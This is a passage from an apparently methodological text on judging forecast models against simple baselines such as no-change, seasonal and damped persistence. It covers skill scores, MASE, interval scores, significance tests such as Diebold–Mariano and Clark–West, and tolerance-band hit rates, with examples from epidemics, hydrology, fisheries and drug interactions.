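A correct model can improve least on a no-change forecast when predicting one step ahead on a slow-moving, accurately measured series. The possible improvement is largest where no change is plainly a poor forecast, as on a series that has a strong trend or seasonal pattern, or that returns quickly to its average. On those series, beating the no-change forecast is weak evidence for the model, because a forecaster with no model of the causes could have beaten it too. The modeller can check for this by comparing the model with a stronger baseline.

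| Baseline | Forecast for *h* steps ahead | When it is the fair opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The last value | Random walks, and slow-moving series over short horizons |
| Drift | The last value plus *h* times the average past change | Steady trends, with enough data to estimate them |
| Seasonal no-change | The value at the same point of the last full cycle | Daily, weekly or yearly patterns whose level shifts |
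| Long-run mean | The historical average, or the average for that time of year | Stable series whose correlation at that horizon is below one half |
| Weighted mix | *r* times the last value plus 1 − *r* times the long-run mean | Stable series with intermediate correlations |
| Exponential smoothing | A weighted average of recent values | Noisy measurements of a slowly moving level |

The forecaster has to calculate every average, correlation and smoothing weight from data before the origin, as with the model itself.

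The drift forecast is the natural benchmark for quantities that nearly always grow, such as United States national product. For that series, it beat one of the eight sets of forecasts that Zarnowitz compared.

For a seasonal series, the ordinary no-change forecast can be very poor. If a town averages 4 °C in January and 20 °C in July, a no-change forecast made in January for July is 16 degrees too low on average. Last July's temperature, the seasonal no-change forecast, is much better. The average of many past Julys is usually better still, because averaging reduces the effect of any one unusual year. If the deviations from the seasonal pattern are independent, with variance *u*, seasonal no-change has an expected squared error of 2*u*, while the average over *n* years has *u*(1 + 1/*n*). With one year of data the two forecasts are the same. Seasonal no-change is preferable when the whole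 level shifts between years, because the average then includes years with outdated levels.

A no-change forecast can also hold only the deviation from the usual pattern constant. If today is three degrees warmer than normal for the date, the forecast for next week is three degrees above normal for that date. Voyant and colleagues applied a seasonal adjustment of this sort to temperatures at Nancy, and it cut the persistence error ten steps ahead from 39% to 20% of the mean. A model with an error one third lower than that of ordinary persistence would have been less accurate than the adjusted version.

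The weighted mix in the table is the forecast with *a* = *r* from the calculation above. Murphy proposed it as a standard of reference for weather forecasts. He wrote in 1992 that meteorologists had known for more than 30 years that it was more accurate than either no change or the long-run mean, but that it had surprisingly little influence on how they evaluated forecasts. He expected many published skill scores to fall if they adopted it. For example, with a correlation of 0.5, no change and the long-run mean both have an error of *v*, and the mix has an error of 0.75*v*. A model with an error of 0.8*v* would then have a skill of 20% relative to either usual baseline and about −7% relative to the mix.

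Some forecasters now call the mix of persistence and climatology damped persistence. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) uses it as one of the baselines for AI weather models forecasting about a month ahead. The baseline takes the average of the last seven days, subtracts the normal value for the season, and adds part of the difference to the normal value for the target week. For El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, Knaff and Landsea combined persistence and climatology with the recent month-to-month trend in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme* (1997). They deliberately left out any predictor that could be mistaken for model physics.

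These mixes minimise squared error, so another measure can favour a different baseline. In Voyant and colleagues' sunshine data from Ajaccio in Corsica, the mix had a slightly smaller root mean square error than persistence one hour ahead (21.3% against 22.1%) but a larger mean absolute error (13.9% against 11.9%). The best method also varied across the five sites. Depending on the site, exponential smoothing, the version with an additional earlier value, or an average of several simple forecasts had the lowest error averaged over horizons of one to ten hours. Persistence did worse than all three, and worse than the mix, at every site. Voyant and colleagues recommend trying all the simple methods and using the most accurate one as the reference.

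Losing to one of these stronger baselines means something slightly different from losing to no change. Friedman treated no change as the zero point because it contains no theory of change. The weighted mix contains a small one, that deviations fade at a fixed rate, which is roughly true for many series. A mechanistic model that loses to the mix may still describe something real about the system, but its additional equations have not been shown to improve the forecast.

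### How the choice changes the verdict

Epidemics have no single natural baseline. Suppose weekly cases rise from 100 to 150. The no-change forecast for the next week is 150, while a forecast that repeats the growth factor is 225. If growth continues at the same rate, the growth forecast is exact and the no-change forecast is off by 75. If cases level off at 160, the no-change forecast is off by 10 and the growth forecast by 65. The growth forecast is therefore hard to beat while the epidemic spreads steadily but easy to beat near the peak.

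Teams that forecast epidemics often submit their predictions to a shared collection called a forecast hub, which scores them all in the same way. The United States COVID-19 hub used a version of the no-change forecast as its baseline. According to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, the baseline's central forecast was the latest weekly number of deaths, and the range around it was based on the size of earlier weekly changes. Hubs score whole probability distributions, so two baselines with the same central forecast can get different scores if their ranges differ.

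Stapper and Funk (2025), in *Mind the Baseline*, set out criteria for a suitable baseline and compared ten kinds of baseline on data from COVID-19 and influenza hubs. For the same influenza models and outcomes, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline. A reader told only that "most models beat the baseline" therefore can't tell how good the forecasts were.

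None of the ten baselines met all the criteria. A baseline for probability forecasts should be calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall inside its 90% range about 90% of the time, and it should also forecast reasonably well. Stapper and Funk found that calibrated baselines did not necessarily forecast well. A baseline can have the right coverage but very wide ranges, which make it easy to beat.

The choice of baseline also changed the ranking of the models. This can happen when the evaluator divides each week's error by the baseline's error and then averages the ratios, whereas dividing every model's total error by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Suppose model A misses by 2 and 10 in two weeks, and model B by 4 and 6. Against a baseline that misses by 4 and 10, A's ratios average 0.75 and B's average 0.8, so A ranks first. Against a baseline that misses by 10 in both weeks, the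 averages are 0.6 and 0.5, so B ranks first. Missing submissions can have a similar effect, because a team that skips the hard weeks gains or loses depending on how the baseline did in the remaining weeks.

Other evaluations have run into the same difficulty. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* specified only a no-change baseline in advance. Its organisers later added an extrapolation of the last two values and an exponential smoothing model because they wanted baselines that were simple but not completely naive. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* acknowledges that the right baseline for infectious diseases "is not obvious" and calls for research on it. Outside epidemiology, *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks AI models to forecast events in simulated worlds. On one set of numerical questions,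 23 of 24 models beat the no-change forecast, but only 11 beat a baseline that used the changes seen in other runs of the simulation.

Hydrologists' standard score for river-flow models, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), has a version of this problem. It measures a model's skill in squared error against the long-run mean flow. In a river that swells with snowmelt every spring, the mean is far too low in spring and too high for much of the rest of the year. If an average for each calendar day has only 30% of the mean's squared error, a model with an NSE of 0.5 looks respectable but has a skill of −0.67 against the calendar-day average.

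Coderre, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of benchmark selection on spatial patterns of model evaluation metrics*, compared a model with 20 simple baselines, which hydrologists call benchmarks, in 960 North American river basins. The highest values of Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) all came from strongly seasonal rivers. On several seasonal rivers where the model's NSE was above 0.5, it still did worse than the best simple benchmark.

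One response is to build the baseline from the model's own equations. Seibert, Vis and Pool (2026), in *Setting the Bar*, ran a common river model with 1,000 random parameter sets and averaged the simulated flows. The average uses local rain and temperature but no measurements of the river. Models of this type can reach an NSE of 0.8 or more without fitting, especially in wet or snowy places, so Seibert and colleagues reject any fixed pass mark. They also fit the model to each river to get an upper benchmark. A new model's position between the lower and upper benchmarks shows how much of the achievable improvement it has captured. But the upper benchmark is scored on the same years used for fitting, so it measures how closely the model can follow the record and probably overstates how well it could forecast.

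The largest of these comparisons covers the National Water Model, which the United States uses for operational river forecasts. *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty* (Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with 17 benchmarks in about 4,900 basins. Some benchmarks are averages of past flow, and others multiply the rainfall by the share that usually reaches the river. The most elaborate one also spreads the rain over several days and delays it, which takes two fitted parameters. Gründemann and colleagues set up the benchmarks on the same five years of data that the model's developers had used to fit it, then tested the model and the benchmarks on the other years since 1980.

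The best benchmark beat the model in about 30% of the basins where the developers had fitted the parameters to the river, and in almost half of the remaining basins, where they had transferred parameters from elsewhere. Preliminary results suggest that the strongest benchmark varied by region, with past flows doing best in the Rocky Mountains and rainfall shares in much of the dry West. In many of the basins where the model lost, its ordinary scores did not indicate a problem.

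Several features of the test favoured the benchmarks. The benchmarks used local flow records even in basins where the model had not been fitted locally. The model ran without the corrections from recent observations that it receives in operation, and the test used daily averages, although the model's main purpose is to forecast flood peaks within hours. Gründemann and colleagues also picked the best of the 17 benchmarks in each basin by its score in the test years. One may score well by luck, and nobody could have known in advance which it would be. The results also depended on the measure they used, the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, variability and bias. When they switched to the NSE, the model's share of wins rose from about 70% to 79% in the fitted basins and from about 50% to 63% in the others.

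A forecaster can avoid choosing a baseline with hindsight by using an earlier stretch of data to pick it. ChandraMohan (2026), in *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models*, did this for hourly electricity demand, which has both a daily and a weekly cycle. The candidates were the value from a day earlier, the value from a week earlier, a rule that depends on the weekday, and a blend of the daily and weekly values. For forecasts a week ahead, a general-purpose forecasting model called Chronos-Bolt clearly beat the weekly value in 21 of 30 cases. It clearly beat the baseline picked on earlier data in only 14, and its median gain fell from 17.3% to 11.9%. In some test periods the picked baseline did worse than the weekly value, so this method does not always pick the most accurate baseline.

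## Measuring the gain and testing whether it is chance

After choosing a baseline, the evaluator has to combine many errors into one score. The same model can beat the no-change forecast under one scoring method and lose to it under another. Even a clear lead may be due to chance if it comes from only a few held-out points.

### Scores relative to a baseline

For squared errors, the skill score is

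$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the outcome at held-out point *i*, *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's forecast and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the baseline's. Both sums cover the same points. Theil's U, in the version called U2, takes the square root of the fraction, with no change as the baseline:

$$U=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-b_i)^2}}, \qquad \text{skill}=1-U^2$$

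Some textbooks divide every error by the last observed value before calculating U, so that the later, larger values of a growing series don't dominate. A U of 0.9 and a skill score of 0.19 describe the same forecasts, although the second sounds like about twice the improvement. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) calculates U for a survey of professional forecasters of United States output growth. For forecasts of the current quarter from 1985 to 2007, U was 0.68, which is a skill score of 0.54.

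The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) uses absolute errors. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed it in this form:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\dfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|y_i-\hat y_i|}{\dfrac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}$$

MASE divides the model's average error over the *N* held-out points by the average one-step error of the no-change forecast over the *T* training points. Because the denominator comes from the training period, a MASE below one does not guarantee that the model beat the no-change forecast in the test period. Suppose the yearly changes averaged 10 in the training years but only 4 in the test years. A model with an average error of 6 has a MASE of 0.6, while the no-change forecast for the same test years has 0.4. At longer horizons, a model can beat the no-change forecast with a MASE above one. A random walk typically moves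 twice as far in four steps as in one, so the no-change forecast four steps ahead has a MASE of about 2, and a model with 1.8 has beaten it. In both cases, comparing the model's MASE with that of the no-change forecast over the same test points shows which was more accurate.

Some software uses the test period instead. Hallam's function in the R package yardstick does so unless the user supplies the training error. When the software uses the test period, a value below one means that the model beat the no-change forecast on the held-out points.

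Fisheries scientists calculate MASE with the package ss3diags. Its documentation, from NOAA Fisheries, calls the no-change forecast "in-sample", but the package's joint scores weight each denominator by the number of held-out points, which suggests that it calculates the denominator from those points. The package also prints an adjusted MASE, which uses 0.1 as the denominator if the average error of the no-change forecast is below 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. In one example, for the average length of fish in the catch, this lowers the score from 0.36 to 0.10. Raising the minimum to 0.15 lowers it to 0.07, although the forecasts are the same. The no-change error in this example is 0.029, so a model with an error of 0.05 would have an adjusted MASE of 0.5 despite doing much worse than no change.

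A probabilistic forecast gives ranges as well as a central value. Forecast hubs usually score these with the weighted interval score. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − *α*, the interval score is

$$IS_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance by which the outcome falls outside the range})$$

Wide ranges cost points and so do misses. With *K* ranges and a median forecast *m*, the weighted interval score is

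$$WIS=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

The relative weighted interval score is the model's average score divided by the baseline's, and below one the model is better. (When teams have skipped some forecasts, a hub can compare each pair of models on the forecasts they share, take the geometric mean of each model's ratios, and divide by the baseline's.)

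In the earlier example, the last count was 118, the model forecast 130 and the outcome was 121. If the model's 80% range runs from 118 to 142 and the baseline's from 88 to 148, the model scores (4.5 + 2.4)/1.5 = 4.6 and the baseline (1.5 + 6)/1.5 = 5. The relative score is 0.92, so the model does better. Its central forecast missed by three times as much as the baseline's, but the baseline is penalised more for its wide range.

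### How averaging can reverse the verdict

The arithmetic mean of error ratios can make either forecast look worse, depending on which error is the denominator. Suppose a model has errors of 4 and 2 on two series, and the no-change forecast has errors of 2 and 4. The ratios of model error to no-change error are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the model seems 25% worse. The inverse ratios are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so the no-change forecast seems 25% worse. The geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1 in both directions. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026), a collection of industrial forecasting tasks, uses the geometric mean for this kind of ratio.

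Dividing each forecast's error by the matching no-change error is riskier, because the no-change error is sometimes almost zero and one enormous ratio can then determine the average. Hyndman and Koehler point out that the distribution of such ratios has no defined mean. Averaging the errors within a series before dividing is safer.

Percentage errors cause similar trouble when outcomes are close to zero. Suppose one animal population grows from 70 to 100 and another shrinks from 2 to 1, and a model forecasts 98 and 4. Its average error is 2.5 animals, against 15.5 for no change. But the model's percentage errors are 2% and 300%, averaging 151%, while those of no change are 30% and 100%, averaging 65%. The model scores worse because it missed a nearly extinct population by three animals. If an outcome is exactly zero, the percentage is infinite or undefined. Ordinary data can contain zeros,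 as do the lubricant sales and monthly stock returns that Hyndman and Koehler use as examples.

The choice between mean and median matters most when a few errors are very large. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested 24 methods and a plain seasonal no-change forecast on records from their employer, an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians. The data are monthly spending by 1,887 business customers. The main score was the squared-error version of MASE, with the seasonal no-change error in the denominator. A neural network called DeepAR had the best mean score, 0.806 against 0.831 for TimesFM 2.5, a general-purpose forecasting model. By the median, TimesFM came first with 0.519 and DeepAR had 0.523. (DeepAR also skipped about a tenth of the cases, which had too little history for it.)

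The seasonal no-change forecast had a mean score of 1.10 and a median of 0.83. Both would have been exactly one if the denominators had come from the test months, so the denominators probably came from the training months. A median below one therefore doesn't mean that a model beat the seasonal no-change forecast. Prophet, a popular forecasting program, had a median of 0.885, which is worse than the seasonal no-change forecast's 0.83.

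In Islam and Mohammed's comparison, whether a series was the whole-market total or an individual customer mattered more than the choice of average. The company's existing method takes spending in the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent momentum. It ranked second of 19 methods on the whole-market total, where no method was significantly better. On individual customers it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. When they used the same 19 methods and the same forecast origins for both, it still ranked second on the total but 17th on individual customers.

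The total is easier to forecast because the customers' ups and downs largely cancel. In a typical month it moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%. Splitting the market into just five groups of customers dropped the company's method from second to fourteenth of 19 on one measure. The same happened with public sales data from Walmart, where a similar method ranked first of seven on total sales and last on single products in single shops. A modeller who tests an ecosystem model on total biomass could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who tests it species by species.

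The marketplace ranking changed again when Islam and Mohammed scored the methods on their ranges instead of their central forecasts. They built every method's ranges the same way from its past errors, so the differences came from the central forecasts. The method with the most accurate central forecasts ranked eleventh on its ranges. For customers who bought rarely, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.02.

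### Counting wins

One example in the NOAA Fisheries documentation checks a stock model against two surveys of fish abundance. The MASE is 0.50 for the first survey and 0.61 for the second. The lower score is weak evidence that the model forecasts the first survey better, because it comes from a single prediction, while the second score averages five. Only one of the five held-out years had an observation in the first survey. On a logarithmic scale, the model missed that observation by 0.089 and the no-change forecast missed it by 0.177.

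The simplest way to judge such results is to count wins. DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, record only which of two forecasts came closer to each outcome. If neither is better, each comparison is like the toss of a fair coin, and the probability that the model wins *K* out of *N* independent comparisons is

$$P(K)=\frac{1}{2^N}\,\frac{N!}{K!\,(N-K)!}$$

If the model is no better than no change, ten comparisons can turn out in 1,024 equally likely ways. The model wins exactly eight times in 45 of them, nine times in 10 of them and all ten times in one. The probability of at least eight wins is therefore 56/1024, or about 0.055, and that of at least nine is 11/1024, or about 0.011. These are one-sided *p*-values. A two-sided test also allows for the possibility that the model is worse, which doubles the *p*-values to 0.109 and 0.021.

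| Independent forecasts | Wins needed (two-sided test at 5%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible |
| 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 40 | 27 |
| 60 | 39 |

With one held-out point in a series, even a win has a one-sided *p* of 0.5, so it is impossible to test whether the model is better for that series. A study with one held-out point in each of 50 independent series can still test whether the model wins more often than not across all of them.

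Beating the no-change forecast five times out of five on the second fish survey would still give a two-sided *p* of 0.06 in a sign test. The model of mathematics degrees had six forecast origins, so its losses would have been significant by this test only if it had lost at all six. Its average error was larger than that of the no-change forecast, but the difference could be due to chance.

Detecting a small advantage takes many forecasts. If a model truly beats the no-change forecast 60% of the time, an evaluator needs about 200 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

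DelSole and Tippett also plot the count as a path that goes up one step for each win and down one for each loss. If the forecasts are equally good, the path should end within about 2√*N* of zero, and its shape shows when one forecast began to win more often. They applied this to monthly forecasts of El Niño from 1999 onwards, after correcting each model for its average error in earlier years. Within a few years, every other model was significantly ahead of CFSv2. The likely cause was new satellite data, added to CFSv2's starting states in late 1998, which made the correction from earlier years wrong.

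The coin-toss calculation assumes independent comparisons, but monthly forecasts are often not independent. A model that does well during a long El Niño may win ten months in a row for that one reason. DelSole and Tippett tried several corrections, but none fully removed the problem, and the forecast errors remained correlated even after a year. They use the test anyway, arguing that a long winning streak is still a reason to prefer that model next time. That may be enough for choosing the next forecast, but it is weaker evidence that the model has a lasting advantage.

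### Testing the average difference

Suppose a model's error is 1 smaller than the no-change forecast's in nine forecasts and 20 larger in the tenth. Nine wins out of ten is statistically significant, yet the model's average error is 1.1 larger. Counting wins tests the median difference in error, so anyone concerned about large misses needs a test of the mean difference.

The usual choice is the Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists published in 1995. For each held-out point, the evaluator subtracts the model's loss from the baseline's:

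$$d_i=L(y_i,b_i)-L(y_i,\hat y_i), \qquad DM=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt N}$$

The loss *L* can be the squared error, the absolute error or another score. The average difference is *d̄*, and *σ̂* estimates the spread of the differences. If the forecasts are equally accurate on average, *DM* approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are significant at the 5% level. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) shows that MASE fits this procedure and that various other accuracy measures do not.

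Working with differences matters because both forecasts are scored against the same outcomes and tend to have large errors at the same times. Jolliffe and Ebert explain in *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better* that checking whether the two forecasts' separate confidence intervals overlap is less powerful than calculating one interval for the difference.

The normal approximation is too generous in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold therefore multiply the statistic by a factor below one:

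$$DM^{*}=DM\times\sqrt{\frac{N+1-2h+h(h-1)/N}{N}}$$

where *h* is the horizon. They also compare the result with the *t* distribution with *N* − 1 degrees of freedom, which requires larger values for significance. Suppose ten one-step forecasts have an average difference of 4 in the model's favour, with a standard deviation of 6. The original statistic is 2.11, with a *p* of about 0.035. The correction reduces it to 2.00, and the *t* distribution gives a *p* of about 0.08. The confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −0.5 to 8.5, so the data are consistent with a large improvement or a slight loss.

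Forecasts several steps ahead overlap. A forecast made in March for the following March and one made in April for the following April share eleven months of unexpected events, so they tend to go wrong together. The test allows for this by adding covariances to the variance:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

Here *γ*<sub>0</sub> is the variance of the loss differences and *γ<sub>j</sub>* is the covariance between differences *j* steps apart. If the loss differences for three-step forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 at one step apart and 0.3 at two, the variance of their mean is 2.8 times as large as it would be for independent forecasts. Sixty such forecasts then contain about as much information as 21 independent ones.

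The test period may be too short to estimate those covariances. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found that the estimated variance is often negative in small samples, which makes the statistic meaningless. In Shin and Schor's simulations with 75 forecasts twelve steps ahead, the original test found a significant difference between equally accurate forecasts about 16% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The small-sample correction reduced this to 11%.

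Fixed-smoothing tests worked better. They allow for the uncertainty in the variance estimate by using higher cut-offs, and their false-positive rates were close to 5%. The choice of test changed the result for professional forecasts of current-quarter growth from 2007 to 2016. The original test gave a statistic of 2.79 and the corrected one 2.76, both significant against no change. One fixed-smoothing test gave 2.26, below its cut-off of about 2.64, and the three other alternatives also found no significant difference. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing results when the methods disagree.

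A result that isn't significant does not show that two forecasts are equally good. After adjustment for false positives, the tests in one set of Shin and Schor's simulations detected a real difference only about 10% of the time with 75 one-step forecasts. With 1,000 forecasts, most of the tests detected it at least 70% of the time. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares two groups of neural networks with a no-change forecast on 966 days of the S&P 500 share index. Both groups had slightly larger errors than the no-change forecast, but neither difference was significant. The paper attributes the lack of significance to low statistical power and does not conclude that the networks match the no-change forecast.

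Rare, extreme losses can also make the test unreliable. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) found that if extreme values are common enough to make the variance infinite, a test intended to give 5% false positives can give up to 70%. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) analyses a different problem, which affects ranges that outcomes seldom leave, such as 99% ranges. Only outcomes outside a range show that it is too narrow, so until there are enough of them, the Diebold–Mariano test tends to favour whichever range is narrower.

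### Models that contain the no-change forecast

A logistic model restarted from the last observation includes the no-change forecast as a special case, so statisticians call this forecast nested in the model. If no change is the best forecast, the error in the estimated growth rate increases the model's average error, just as an estimated drift does on a random walk. A useless model should therefore be expected to do worse than the no-change forecast rather than equally well.

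This makes a tie better evidence for the model than it looks. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for the expected loss as follows:

1. For each held-out point, calculate the squared error of the small model, here no change, and the squared error of the larger one.
2. Calculate the squared difference between the two forecasts, and subtract it from the larger model's squared error.
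3. Subtract that adjusted error from the small model's squared error.
4. Average the results over all held-out points and divide by the standard error of the average. A value above 1.645 is significant in a one-sided test at 5%. With overlapping forecasts, the standard error has to allow for the correlation.

The algebra is short when the small model is no change. Let *a* be the actual change and *g* the change that the model predicted. The squared errors are *a*² for no change and (*a* − *g*)² for the model, and the squared difference between the forecasts is *g*². The raw and adjusted gains are then

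$$a^2-(a-g)^2 = 2ag-g^2, \qquad a^2-\bigl[(a-g)^2-g^2\bigr]=2ag$$

If changes are unpredictable, *ag* averages zero. The raw gain then averages minus *g*², a loss, while the adjusted gain averages zero, so the test should compare the average adjusted gain with zero. A positive average of *ag* means that the predicted changes contain some information about the actual ones.

In the running example, the count rose from 118 to 121 and the model forecast 130, so *a* is 3 and *g* is 12. The raw gain is 72 − 144 = −72 and the adjusted gain is +72. The adjusted gain is positive because the model correctly predicted a rise, even though its forecast was much worse than no change. If it did this every year, it would pass the Clark–West test and still forecast worse than the last observation.

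Whether this happens depends on how far the predicted changes overshoot. Suppose the actual changes are on average 0.3 times the predicted ones, plus unpredictable noise. The adjusted gain then averages 0.6*g*², but the raw gain averages −0.4*g*². The adjusted gain is positive for any positive multiple, but the forecasts beat no change only if the multiple is above one half. A forecaster who knew the multiple could shrink the predicted changes to 0.3 of their size and turn the loss into a gain of 0.09*g*². Jewson and Hawkins proposed this kind of shrinking, and here, as in their method, the forecaster would have to estimate the multiple from data before the origin.

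The Clark–West test therefore checks for any predictable signal in the changes. Someone who has to use the forecasts wants to know whether their errors were smaller, which the raw comparison shows. According to *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, the Diebold–Mariano test is for comparing forecasts, not the models behind them. *The Continuing Puzzle of Short Horizon Exchange Rate Forecasting* argues that in many studies researchers overstated their success, partly because they misinterpreted tests for nested models.

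Clark and West give an example of a model that passes one test and fails the other. They made 80 forecasts of quarterly growth in the United States economy from 1985 to 2004. The smaller model used only the previous quarter's growth, and the larger one added an index of economic activity. When they fitted both to a moving window of recent data, the larger model had a slightly larger mean squared error, 3.93 against 3.89. The adjustment subtracts about 1 from the larger model's error, which gives a significant test statistic of 2.07. The index contained useful information, but using it did not improve the forecasts. When Clark and West fitted both models to all past data instead, the larger model had the smaller error, 3.67 against 3.80.

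In 48 sets of their simulations with useless extra parameters, a test on the raw errors typically rejected the small model less than 1% of the time, when it should have done so 10% of the time. The adjusted test typically rejected it 8% of the time. In one case where the extra variable did help, the adjusted test detected this 19% of the time and the raw test 3%.

The raw Diebold–Mariano test is unreliable partly because its ratio no longer has its usual distribution if the small model is correct. In that case, the two forecasts become almost identical as the data accumulate, so the average loss difference and its variance both shrink towards zero. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) avoids this problem by averaging the two models' errors over stretches of the test period that only partly overlap.

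Applying Clark and West's correction to dynamical models requires some caution. Their theory covers linear regressions that forecast each horizon directly, whereas a dynamical model is usually nonlinear and reaches a distant horizon step by step. They note that the calculation is just as easy for nonlinear models but that some of the theory may not carry over. The correction loses its original justification when a model starts from its fitted curve. Such a model doesn't contain the no-change forecast, because with zero growth it stays at the fitted value instead of the last observation.

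### Many series and many models

Testing a model on many series gives more evidence, but less than the number of forecasts suggests, because one harsh winter or recession can affect all the series at once. If the loss differences of 100 series have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, their average is about as uncertain as the average of five independent series. One solution is to average the loss differences across all series in each period and apply the Diebold–Mariano test to the resulting series.

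Islam and Mohammed tested their results this way. For the market total, they had 126 errors per method, and no method was significantly better than the company's. For individual customers, they pooled 66,068 errors, and nearly every difference was significant. Because all customers share the same calendar months, Islam and Mohammed repeated the test on 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods that had beaten the company's remained significantly better. Averaging can also reduce correlation over time. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) averages daily loss differences within each month and tests the monthly averages, which have little correlation from one month to the next.

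With so many errors, a difference can be statistically significant even if it is too small to matter. Which method does better can also depend on the error measure. For example, LightGBM beat the company's method in 65% of cases and had a lower average scaled error, but its pooled absolute errors were significantly larger.

Comparing many models also raises the risk that the best result is due to chance. If 20 useless models each make ten independent forecasts, the chance that at least one wins nine or more is about 19%, compared with about 1% for a single model. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results. The evaluator sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. The largest *p*-value below its threshold counts as significant, and so does every smaller one. *Do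 Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026) applies the procedure to 60 combinations of signal and currency with a limit of 5%, so the threshold is 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, for the smallest *p*-value and about 0.008 for the tenth smallest. The procedure works only if the evaluator includes every comparison, even those left out of the published paper.

Another safeguard is to choose the model on earlier data and score it on later data. Islam and Mohammed replayed their company's rule for doing this, which averages the three methods that did best for a customer at earlier origins. At first the rule looked much worse than always using the company's standard method, because they had divided its root mean square error by a mean absolute error, which is smaller, and so had inflated its score but not the others. After they corrected this, the rule scored 0.724 and the standard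 method 0.946, where lower is better. Picking the best single method for each case with hindsight would have scored 0.540, a 43% improvement over the standard method, but the rule, which used only data available at the time, achieved an improvement of about 24%.

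## What a tolerance band measures

With a tolerance band of plus or minus 25%, a forecast *ŷ* of an outcome *y* is a hit if

$$0.75\,y \le \hat y \le 1.25\,y$$

People who act on forecasts often find the hit rate, the share of forecasts that fall within a set margin of error, more useful than a skill score, because they can base the margin on the decision they face. Suppose a catch limit for a fish stock is safe as long as the stock forecast is no more than 25% off. A hit rate of 80% then means the limit will be safe in about four years out of five. The fishery manager can't read that directly from a skill score of 0.3.

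But the hit rate also depends on things unrelated to the model, such as how much the series moves in one step, how many variables have to be right at once, and how large the values are.

### The hit rate of the no-change forecast

The no-change forecast is within 25% of the outcome if the series has risen by no more than a third or fallen by no more than a fifth. In logarithms, the change has to lie between −0.223 and 0.288. If the changes in the logarithm are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation *s*, the expected hit rate is

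$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.288}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.223}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the result for three bands.

| Standard deviation of log changes | Within ±10% | Within ±25% | Within ±50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.15 | 50% | 90% | over 99% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.40 | 20% | 48% | 80% |

Suppose a model has a hit rate of 80% with the 25% band. If the series has a standard deviation of 0.15, the model did worse than a no-change forecast, which would hit 90% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.40, the model did far better than no change. A reader who sees only the 80% can't tell whether the model beat the no-change forecast.

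The no-change forecast's hit rate also depends on the horizon. On a random walk, the typical change over four steps is twice the change over one, so for the series with a typical one-step change of 0.15, the hit rate falls from 90% to about 60%. A model whose hit rate falls from 85% to 75% loses to the no-change forecast at one step but beats it at four.

Pharmacologists ran into the same problem with drug interactions. They use models of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug to predict the effect of adding a second drug. They measure this effect as the ratio of a patient's total exposure to the first drug when taking both to the exposure when taking it alone. Under the two-fold rule, a prediction is successful if it lies between half and twice the observed ratio. *Predicting Food–Drug Interactions between Piperine and CYP3A4 Substrate Drugs Using PBPK Modeling* describes this as the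 most common margin, although some researchers use three-fold or 1.5-fold.

A ratio of 1 means that the drugs don't interact, so a pharmacologist who predicted "no interaction" for every pair of drugs would succeed whenever the observed ratio was between 0.5 and 2. In *Critique of the Two-fold Measure of Prediction Success for Ratios* (2011), Guest and colleagues pointed out that this two-fold rule is biased towards success when interactions are weak. A collection with many weak interactions can make any prediction method look good.

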